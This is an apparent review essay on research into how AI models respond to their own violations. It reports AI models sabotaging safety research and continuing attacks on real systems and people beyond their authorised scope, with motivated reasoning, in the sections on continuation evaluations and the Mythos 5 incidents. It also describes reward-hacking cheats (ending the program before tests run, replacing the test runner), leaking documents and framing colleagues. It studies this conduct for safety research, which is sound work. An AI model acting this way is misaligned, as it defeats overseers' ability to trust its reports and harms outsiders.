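Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most of their tests, a model wrote code or took an action on a computer, then rated it from 0 to 10 for correctness or risk. It gave the rating either in the same reply as the act or in its next reply, when the user asked for one. In the baseline, it gave the rating in a new conversation, where the act appeared in the user's message. Models often rated the same act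 as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own turn, a tendency the researchers call self-attribution bias.

### Going easy on its own code

The clearest results come from software repairs, because tests can show whether each repair works. Khullar and colleagues used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen working repair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

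| Model rating GPT-5's code | Where the code appears | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A user's message in a new conversation | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | The reply that also contains the rating | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5's previous turn | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude's own turn, as if it had written the code | 0.99 |

In a new conversation, GPT-5 ranked about 1 in 100 pairs of repairs in the wrong order. When it had just written the code, it got 8 to 11 in 100 wrong. Its ratings rose more for failed repairs than for working ones, so it was most lenient when there was a failure to excuse. It could evidently recognize the failures, since it did so in the new conversation. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed accurate when GPT-5's code appeared in Claude's own turn, so the format alone doesn't explain GPT-5's drop in accuracy.

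Khullar and colleagues also tested acts that come closer to a moral violation than a failed repair does. They planted comments in code that led models to write insecure repairs, and kept only the cases where this worked. In one setting, self-attribution made a model five times as likely to approve such a repair. In a simulated office where models could leak confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation but 0 when the leak was its own earlier act. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

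Simply telling a model that it had written the insecure code made little difference to how it rated the code. Its average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other, whether the prompt named the model, another model or nobody as the author. In contrast, Wang and Koch found that GPT-4o readily adopted a planted answer when the prompt called it "your previous answer". The difference may be that GPT-4o saw only a position on a scale, whereas a model rating code can read the code.

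The bias was strongest for work the model had produced itself, and it was often absent when a model rated another model's code placed in its own turn. This fits the evidence that post-trained models are more certain when continuing their own text, though nobody has shown that the same mechanism is responsible. But ratings also shifted in some computer-use scenarios that the researchers had written, and the direction of the shift differed between models for ready-made essays.

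Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason about the risk of its code and found no consistent effect on the bias. In some cases the bias weakened as the reasoning got longer, perhaps because the exchange then looked less like the model's own unaided output.

Self-attribution bias doesn't require discomfort. A reply that offers a repair implies that the repair is good, so the model is unlikely to follow it with a rating of 2 out of 10. The bias also doesn't show that the model has relaxed a standard, because the model still rates the same leak as dangerous in a new conversation. Researchers could test whether the standard shifts within a conversation by asking a model that has just leaked a document to rate somebody else's leak.

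### Sticking with a failing choice

People often put more money into a failing project because they have already put money into it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. One explanation, from dissonance theory, is that giving up would mean admitting that the first decision was wrong. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, people invested most in a failing division of a company when they had chosen that division themselves.

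In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) repeated this with OpenAI's o4-mini. Playing a finance executive, the model gave $10 million of research money to one of two divisions and learned how that division had performed. It then split another $20 million between them. In half of the 2,000 trials, a predecessor had made the first investment instead.

| Who made the first investment | Later funding for that division if it did badly | Later funding for that division if it did well |
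|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

The model gave a failing division slightly less money if it had chosen that division itself, the reverse of what Staw found in people. As an adviser, it supported none of 500 proposals to put more money into a failing division.

Escalation did appear in two other set-ups, though neither result is very convincing. Barkett and colleagues report that two copies of o4-mini discussing the investment escalated in 46.2% of trials when one copy was in charge and in 99.2% when they were equals. But the paper also gives these two numbers as the average share of money that went to one division, and they are inconsistent with the overall average it reports, so the analysis may contain a mistake.

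In the other set-up, the prompt described o4-mini as an executive who had championed a failing division for more than twenty years, owned stock options tied to it, was getting divorced and had a child's tuition to pay. On average, o4-mini gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget. Barkett and colleagues had no comparison group without these pressures, and stock options are a financial reason to support a division regardless of what happened in the past. The model also hadn't made any of the executive's earlier decisions.

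So o4-mini didn't escalate its commitment when it had made the first decision itself, but it did favour a failing division when the prompt gave it a history and a strong interest in defending that history. Making a poor investment also breaks no rule, so these trials provide little evidence about how a model treats its own violations.

### Taking over from a model that misbehaved

Researchers often test a model's conduct by giving it a history in which misconduct has already begun and seeing whether it continues. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used this kind of continuation evaluation on four Claude models. Its April 2026 paper, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, covers 297 scenarios in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company.

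None of the models sabotaged the research unprompted. But if each of the 297 scenarios counts as one independent run, this result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

For the continuation evaluation, UK AISI had a separate model begin sabotage attempts, including the reasoning behind them. It cut these off at various points and gave them to the tested models as the work so far. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. When Mythos Preview continued a history that included reasoning about sabotage, what it told users was inconsistent with its own reasoning in 65% of cases. For Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 5% to 8%.

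Because the researchers chose which runs contained sabotage, the difference between none and a few per cent is reasonable evidence that a history of misconduct can lead to more misconduct. But these histories also contained a plan to sabotage the work, so a model may have been following the plan, regardless of how it judged the past act. All four models could also reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked, which may have made them behave better.

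Models can also take over a milder kind of misconduct. In Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, models ran a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged them to favour the environment. The researchers measured how far each model departed from its instructions:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − B) / T

A is the money in stocks that fit the instructions, B is the money in stocks that don't, and T is the total budget. If a fund has $70 million in stocks that fit and $30 million in stocks that don't, its drift is 0.3.

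The newer models showed almost no drift when working alone for 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then had them take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further after taking over. Versions that reasoned before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

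In a related test, models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had failed to switch from cutting emissions to making profits when its instructions required it. The new models often recognised the right goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but failed to sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. Models inherited less drift in a simulated emergency room, where they only had to rank patients, so the effect seems to depend a lot on the task.

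Menon and colleagues also tested how models respond to their own past actions. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers rewrote its instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and the reasoning version of Sonnet 4.5 usually did too.

This shows that some models will follow their own past conduct rather than a current rule. However, that conduct was obedient at the time, so there was no violation to excuse. No comparison had a model continue from an identical history produced by another model, so the result doesn't show whether authorship mattered.

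### Whose history is it?

A supplied history is a good substitute for a model's own violation only if the model responds to both in the same way. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied prefill awareness, a model's ability to distinguish its own output from text that someone has inserted or edited. In a test similar to UK AISI's, they had models continue from histories of serious misconduct, then asked the models whether they had written the earlier messages. Claude Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of these histories.

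Continuation evaluations may therefore understate what a model would do after a violation of its own. Suppose a model disowns 88% of supplied histories and continues the misconduct in 7% of cases overall. If it never continues a history that it disowns, it must continue 58% of the others. If disowning a history makes no difference, it continues 7% of both kinds. (The figures of 88% and 7% come from different models and different tests, so this only illustrates how wide the range is.)

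But the 88% may not measure recognition, because Opus 4.5 might deny having written anything so bad even if it had. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues would have needed examples of serious misconduct by Opus 4.5 itself, which are hard to obtain.

Their results on ordinary software tasks give some reason for suspicion. Some models were more likely to claim authorship of work that had succeeded than of work that had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 denied authorship of nearly everything, including most of its own successes. In one set of tests, Opus 4.5 relied partly on hidden formatting marks that the testing software had added.

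Wang and colleagues wanted to test whether models recognise text they didn't write, separately from whether they refuse bad content, so they used harmless questions, such as whether a model prefers independent or blockbuster games. They kept the questions that a model answered consistently, then inserted text arguing for the other answer into the model's turn. They recorded whether the model detected the insertion when asked, and whether it resisted by going back to its usual answer.

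When the inserted text took the form of reasoning, Opus 4.5 detected it about 35% of the time, with no false alarms, and resisted it 49% of the time. Detection and resistance often occurred separately, with a correlation of only 0.08 across models, mechanisms and directions. An unfamiliar writing style mainly affected detection, while a clash with the model's usual preference mainly affected resistance.

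A model may therefore decline to continue misconduct because the conduct is bad, without noticing that someone else wrote the history. That kind of refusal should carry over to the model's own violations, but a refusal that depends on the model recognising text it didn't write would not. We can't tell which kind occurred from the percentages in a continuation evaluation. When Wang and colleagues only asked models to continue a conversation, the models almost never mentioned that a turn had been replaced, even those that could often detect the replacement when asked. This makes recognition less likely to explain most refusals, although a model can respond to a cue without mentioning it.

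The error could also go in the other direction, because a supplied history may contain a more explicit plan for misconduct than the tested model would ever write. The model might then continue that plan more often than it would continue its own, more hesitant violation.

### After violations that really happened

Two investigations from 2026 examine a model's own violations. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security exercises. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to attack a fictional company. Anthropic had told it that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Over nearly 1,900 actions, Mythos 5 acted on real systems while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that they were simulated.

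Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run separately to other copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly reached that conclusion for only about 1%. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the copies were asked directly whether the evidence came from real systems, while the original was working on its task and didn't address this 27% of the time. But in the remaining 72% of cases, it described the evidence as part of the simulation.

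Anthropic also went back to many points in the run and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to a harmful plan, the model admitted this was possible in about 88% of its answers. By action 250 the figure had fallen to about 15%, and it was close to zero when the model carried out the plan, around action 1,400.

In a person, this would look like rationalisation. It would fit the action-based model of dissonance particularly well, because the admissions disappeared after the commitment but before the main harm. However, by then the context contained many of the model's own statements that everything was simulated, so another denial was the consistent way to continue. After the software replaced the older text with a summary for the second time, admissions rose back to about 40%, as we would expect if the accumulated text had been responsible,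 but after the first summary they had fallen almost to zero.

The dangerous actions themselves seem to have had little immediate effect on how often Mythos 5 admitted possible harm. It did so in 13% of answers straight after a dangerous action and in 17% after other actions, a difference Anthropic treats as only weak evidence of rationalisation.

Mythos 5 also probably didn't need its excuse. At one point in the run, Anthropic added evidence that the environment was real and let the model continue. The share of runs in which its reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time. If the model needed to believe in a simulation to continue, undermining that belief should have stopped at least some of the runs. Only an unmistakable statement that the target was on the public internet ended that course of action completely,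 and even then the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of runs.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI (2026) found a similar gap after another incident, in July 2026, when Mythos 5 targeted real people who had nothing to do with its exercise. They took a summary of the model's work from just before a harmful step, added up to 16 pieces of information showing that one of these people was real, and let the model continue with simulated tools. With about four pieces added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was outside its task. Even with all 16, it continued in every run. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

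Järviniemi and colleagues then looked for clearly invalid arguments in the models' answers about whether the person was real. All those they found supported the conclusion that the person was simulated, and Mythos 5 produced the most. They call this a form of motivated reasoning and think it probably reflects a tendency to complete assigned tasks.

This explanation differs from dissonance, in which the excuse justifies what someone has already done. Researchers could distinguish the two by questioning the model after the task is over. Excuses should then become less common if they come from a tendency to complete the task, but persist if they come from a need to justify the past act.

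Whatever produced the excuses, Mythos 5 often acted in ways that it described as harmful and out of bounds when asked separately. It didn't have to relax its stated standard before continuing, so these runs seem to fit poorly with the idea that a violation weakens the standard, which then leads to another violation.

The model's recent activity may have mattered more. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied the number of turns between the reminder and the model's continuation.

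| Turns since the reminder | Runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects that it also influenced how the model interpreted evidence. A simpler possibility is that reminders have less effect the further back they are in the conversation. To test this, the researchers would need runs in which the same amount of unrelated text followed the reminder. The turns in between presumably also ignored the reminder, and an assistant that has ignored an instruction three times is likely to ignore it again.

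Järviniemi and colleagues also gave Mythos 5's history to six other models. All except Claude Opus 5.5 frequently continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The researchers separately tested models on 100 new scenarios in which the history described failed attempts at the task but no attack on outsiders. Mythos 5 attempted the final harmful step in 60% of these runs, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

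Several models that rarely got that far on their own often did so when they took over from Mythos 5. This suggests that the history had a large effect, but the two tests also differed in other ways. A model that took over from Mythos 5 started one step from the end, while a model in the new scenarios had to go through every stage. GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles for stopping, so it might have gone further in an easier scenario. The newer Claude models also suspected more often that their alignment was being tested, which makes their low rates harder to interpret.

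### The missing comparison

The research lacks a comparison of the same model on the same task, with and without a violation that it really committed. This should be easier to arrange with a model than with people. If researchers run a model many times from exactly the same context, whether it breaks a rule in a given run depends on the random selection of words. The runs with and without a violation start out identical, almost as if the researchers had assigned the violations at random.

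Both groups would then need the same new opportunity to break a rule, one that the first violation had made neither easier nor more rewarding. Suppose a model doing Nora's job tells some clients the truth about a late order and lies to others. Later in each conversation, it has to report a stock count to a manager who knows nothing about the order. Before the stock count, in a random half of the runs, researchers could ask the model to judge another salesperson's lie, to see whether it had relaxed its standard or only excused its own act.

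Other versions of the history would help explain any difference.

| What the context contains instead of the model's own lie | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|
| The model's own truthful answer | Whether the lie makes another violation more likely |
| The same lie in a user's message, as another assistant's work | Whether it matters that the lie appears as the model's own |
| The same lie inserted in the turn of a model that answered truthfully | Whether it matters that the model really produced the lie |
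| An honest mistake about the order | Whether breaking a rule matters, or just getting something wrong |

The rarer violations are, the more runs researchers would need. Suppose the model lies in 2% of runs, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 10% to 20% in how often it misreports the stock. They would need about 200 runs that included a lie, or about 10,000 runs in total. That is manageable for a short conversation, but not for exercises like the ones Anthropic investigated, which lasted 10 to 34 hours. Sabotage that never occurred in 297 scenarios would be rarer still. Researchers would probably have to start with small violations, such as false delivery dates, and the results might not apply to serious ones.

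## Can training on violations change a model's wider conduct?

Training a model on a lie can affect how it behaves in unrelated conversations. Training therefore resembles lasting attitude change in people more closely than drift within one conversation does.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, software scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. One common method gives each attempt an advantage, which is roughly its score minus the group's average. Suppose a model doing Nora's job answers the same client eight times. The developers don't want it to lie, but an answer scores 1 if the client places an order and 0 otherwise, whether or not it is honest. Two answers give a false delivery date and win the order, while the six honest answers don't win it. The average score is 0.25, so each lying answer has an advantage of 0.75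 and each honest answer has one of −0.25. Training then makes everything in the two lying answers more likely, including any reasoning before the lie, such as "a day's delay won't hurt him".

This model might well lie to the next client too, but it is harder to predict whether it will also start to misreport stock or leak documents.

### From insecure code to harmful advice

The first well-known evidence came from supervised fine-tuning on example answers. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on answers containing code with undisclosed security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to programming, GPT-4o then told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make quick money, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call this spread of bad behavior beyond the training task emergent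 misalignment.

Betley's team also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code presented as educational. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025), neither kind of training had the same effect. The educational code was insecure too, so the apparent reason for writing it seems to matter.

The effect is often small in other models. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites tests of nine open models in which insecure code raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0.07% to 0.68%. Domingues and colleagues made a broader comparison, training eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measuring eight kinds of bad conduct outside the subject of the training. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

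shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model's rate of deceptive answers rises from 60% to 80%, the shift is 0.5. The average was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The shift was close to zero when the researchers trained models on the same questions with good answers, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain it.

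The two newest models shifted least, but the Qwen result may partly reflect the training method, which left much of that model's unusual design untouched. Ministral also did worse on tests of ability, so some of its shift may be damage rather than a change in conduct. The results also depend heavily on which questions are asked. On the eight questions Betley's team used, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers in these models, although they showed more discrimination on a separate test.

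Training can cause wider misalignment even when the examples contain no violation. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 by training it to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes didn't have this effect. In a similar test by Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) were misaligned after training on unusual tastes. Perhaps odd answers suggest an author unlike the usual careful assistant, even when they break no rule.

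Minor features of the data can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a misaligned model seemed to recover almost at once after a few good examples, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the researchers removed that difference, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

### When a model learns to cheat

In all these experiments, the model imitated answers that someone else had supplied. Reinforcement learning comes closer to the model violating its own principles, because it strengthens actions that the model itself produced.

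In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published the main study of this kind. They taught models ways to cheat on programming tests, either through invented documents or in the prompt, and then trained them on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training where the cheats worked. One cheat ended the program before any test ran, so the software recorded a success. As Kaplan describes, a model that learned to cheat also behaved worse on six other evaluations, including tests for sabotage and for pretending to be aligned. More safety training on chat-style prompts made its chat answers look aligned, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

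In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the spread in Llama-3.3-70B. They gave the model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and described two ways to cheat. Their misalignment score averaged ten measures, such as whether the model would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or falsely accuse a colleague of breaking trading rules. In five runs where the model learned to cheat, it ended with scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Misalignment rose as cheating began, with no such rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

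Whether a run learned to cheat depended partly on chance, so the runs that did may have differed in other ways. Jose and Stastny also trained models on a repaired version of the tasks, where cheating was impossible. These models were less misaligned too, which makes it much more likely that the cheating caused the difference.

Other attempts had weaker results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models at UK AISI. All four learned to cheat in most set-ups where the prompt described the cheats, even though it asked them not to cheat. Their wider misconduct varied. Among the main runs that relied on the prompt alone, Olmo 32B had the highest average. It misbehaved in 6.4% of tests overall and framed a colleague in 27% of the tests for that behaviour, while GPT-OSS-120B hardly changed. One run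 of Olmo 7B, which was also trained on invented documents about the cheats, misbehaved in 14.8% of tests overall and framed a colleague in 71% of the tests for that behaviour.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no wider misconduct. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a more varied set of tasks and let the models discover the cheats. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat", and it learned to replace the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. Yet both models scored close to zero for misconduct on MacDiarmid's six evaluations, apart from one that Kimi had sometimes failed even before training.

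The models had learned to break the rule routinely, but they also showed no change in a test of whether they thought this kind of cheating was bad. Both models did develop emergent misalignment when Yudelson and Ivanov had them imitate bad examples, so they are not simply immune to it.

Learned cheating seems to carry over to new tasks more readily than it leads to other misconduct. Yudelson and Ivanov's models cheated more on several unfamiliar tasks, though not all. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that learned cheating also spread to unfamiliar subjects in small open models.

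The published results may also overstate how often wider misconduct follows. A commenter on *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* says that several earlier attempts to produce it by rewarding cheating failed and were never published. This is only one person's recollection, but unpublished failures did make the small experiments on choice and attitude change look stronger than they were.

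### Permission during training

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented it from becoming broadly misaligned, though it still cheated. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny used a prompt telling the model that the only goal was to pass the tests and that cheating counted as aligned behaviour in this case. Their models learned to cheat but otherwise behaved about as well as models that hadn't.

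Golechha and colleagues couldn't confirm this. In their test, models that had received such prompts showed the most misconduct on two evaluations. However, they agree that the low rates and wide error bars make it hard to conclude much.

Tan and colleagues showed the principle with a harmless example. They trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters, with a prompt saying that it always spoke Spanish. When they removed the prompt, the model answered in English but often still used capitals. The prompt had already accounted for the Spanish, so training did little to make the model use Spanish in general.

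A prompt's effect depends on its content. A prompt about a subtle error in the model's code reduced emergent misalignment, while a similar one that didn't mention the error did not. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, likewise found that unrelated instructions worked poorly. Prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally prevented more of it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four tests. But small changes in wording could have large effects. Replacing "behave" with "respond" in one instruction made it much less effective.

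Tan and colleagues suggest that a good prompt makes the training answers less surprising. In the simplest case, supervised fine-tuning pushes the model toward a piece of text with a strength proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that text. If the prompt raises p from 1% to 90%, 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.10. This puts less pressure on the weights to change in ways that would also affect other conversations.

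### Is permission like the $20?

The students whom Festinger and Carlsmith paid $20 to lie had a good outside reason for doing so, and the lie hardly affected their opinion of the tasks. A model with permission to cheat also has an outside reason, and its wider conduct changes less. In both cases, an excused act is weaker evidence about the actor. Wichers and colleagues' correlations also fit this comparison, because a stronger excuse should prevent more change.

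If the comparison holds, forbidding the act should also make misconduct spread more, because the model then has no excuse. Yudelson and Ivanov tested this by telling their models during training that cheating was terrible and evil. The models soon went back to cheating but still showed no wider misconduct. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because these models barely changed under any conditions.

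Another prompt that Tan and colleagues used, "You are a malicious, evil assistant," greatly reduced emergent misalignment but is harder to compare to the $20 payment. It doesn't excuse bad answers, just as telling a student that he is a malicious liar would hardly reassure him about his lie. But it does make bad answers more predictable, so its effect fits the explanation based on surprise rather than the one based on excuses.

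Jose and Stastny's main experiment raises a further problem for a dissonance explanation. Before training Llama on the coding tasks, they trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to describe cheating favourably, defended that view in debates and approved more of its own cheating. Under dissonance theory, a person with these opinions would have little to reconcile after cheating. Yet when the model learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents.

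Psychologists have rarely changed people's moral standards and then observed their conduct, which is roughly what this experiment did with a model. After its stated attitude became more lenient, the model learned to cheat faster and behaved worse elsewhere. However, the documents also explained how to cheat, and they made the model more willing to disrupt monitoring even before it had learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and misalignment, despite what the model said about cheating.

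Another experiment tested the role of associations with a different set of documents, which claimed that models that cheat prefer consequentialist ethics, the view that an act's results decide whether it is right. Neither the documents nor the cheating alone changed the model's answers much, but together they made its answers noticeably more consequentialist. What the model had learned about cheats therefore affected what else changed when it began to cheat. This is consistent with the model inferring from its act what type of actor it is, which doesn't require discomfort.

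Prompts can still bring the bad behaviour back after inoculation. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a model scored 0.21 for misalignment with an ordinary prompt and 0.51 with a prompt that mentioned quarantine, as its training prompts had. On less familiar tests, the score rose from 0.17 to 0.37. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring the behaviour back more strongly when they put the model in an internal state close to its state during training. A student paid $20 to lie might also lie again for another $20, but we wouldn't expect the second payment to make him dishonest about other things.

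### Excuses that follow the reward

Training can also change the reasons a model gives. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) introduced the term "RL-induced motivated reasoning" for an effect of reinforcement learning (RL) on user feedback that could be manipulated. After this training, models wrote reasoning that supported harmful answers and tended to describe those answers as harmless when asked about them later.

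Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained copies of Llama 3 8B over ten rounds, rewarding them for different habits. One copy learned to comply with harmful requests, and others learned to recommend safe or risky choices, or immediate or delayed payoffs. Each copy was also given written principles that opposed its habit. As training went on, the models followed the principles less and distorted them more. One model argued that a racist essay would help society because it would make people angry about racism.

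Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated from 1 to 5 how far the reasoning was a pretext. One of the researchers also rated 50 examples, and 46 of those ratings were within a point of Gemini's.

The principles appeared only in the tests, so training couldn't have rewarded excuses for breaking them. Training had strengthened an answer and the reasoning that led to it, and when a principle conflicted with that answer, the model wrote reasoning that got around the principle. It did this for safe choices as well as risky ones, which suggests that the excuses don't require a guilty conscience. The model also wrote them before the answer, not after it.

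Training a model with rewards doesn't always strengthen its excuses. After the incidents with Mythos 5, Anthropic searched its training records and found similar biased reasoning that didn't become more common as training progressed. Newer models showed less of it, and adding more training tasks about alignment reduced it further. Howe and Carroll were more likely to see excuses increase because they deliberately rewarded habits that the principles they introduced later would forbid.

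### Answers with and without reasoning

A model changed by training on harmful answers may not show the change when it reasons before answering. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers containing subtly harmful advice. He then asked the model unrelated questions about whether it would take more resources or autonomy than its task needed. The table shows how many percentage points the share of acceptable answers fell compared with the same model trained only on correct advice.

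| Harmful share of training answers | Fall with reasoning on | Fall with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model appeared almost unaffected even when three-quarters of its training answers were harmful, and its answers became clearly worse only at 90%. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose, and measurements of the model's internal activity also changed steadily. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no separate reasoning stage, showed a similar decline.

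In a follow-up with the 75% version, the fall was about 21 points when the model did no reasoning and 5 points when it reasoned for up to 256 tokens, or a few short paragraphs. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots also seemed to reduce the fall a little, though Kaplan is less sure of that result.

Kaplan compared the model's reasoning with its answers and found the reasoning acceptable about as often as the answers, or more often. In the version trained only on harmful advice, acceptable reasoning was followed by an unacceptable answer in 22 of 335 cases, and unacceptable reasoning by an acceptable answer in 5. The model therefore wasn't reasoning its way to a bad answer and then concealing it.

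Howe and Carroll found the opposite problem, in which the model's reasoning supported the bad answer. The results may differ because the models were trained on different kinds of output. Kaplan trained his model on direct answers, so training may have changed its direct answers more than its reasoning. Howe and Carroll's model wrote reasoning throughout its training, and the rewards strengthened the reasoning along with the answers. To test this explanation, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same harmful answers and include reasoning in the training data for only one.

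Kaplan also placed 100 harmful medical exchanges in the context window of the original Qwen model, written as if the model had given the advice. Its answers to the questions about resources and autonomy didn't get worse, and it gave no harmful advice on the 194 medical questions it answered. It sometimes reasoned until it ran out of space. This is some evidence that training can change a model's wider conduct in ways that a history in the context cannot, but Kaplan ran the test only with reasoning on, which may have hidden an effect.

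### Rewarding a confession

OpenAI has tried rewarding models for admitting their violations. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early version of the method, which trains a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, Manas Joglekar and colleagues used the method to fine-tune GPT-5 Thinking, which then admitted, when asked, that its latest response contained violations.

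The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the OpenAI researchers compare this arrangement to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep the reward for what it did. Suppose passing a test earns 1 point and an honest report earns another. A model that cheats to pass and admits it gets 2 points, one that cheats to pass and denies it gets 1, and one that works honestly, fails and says so also gets 1.

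The training therefore rewards the model for confessing but adds no new incentive to stop cheating. It might still limit how far the cheating affects the model's other conduct, because an open correction, as in the earlier illustration, is evidence of a careful agent. That evidence is weaker, though, when the correction earns a reward whatever the model has done.

A confession also doesn't show the model's attitude to the rule, because the model only has to recognise that it broke the rule. A model doing Nora's job could report every false delivery date to its developers and still keep giving clients false dates.
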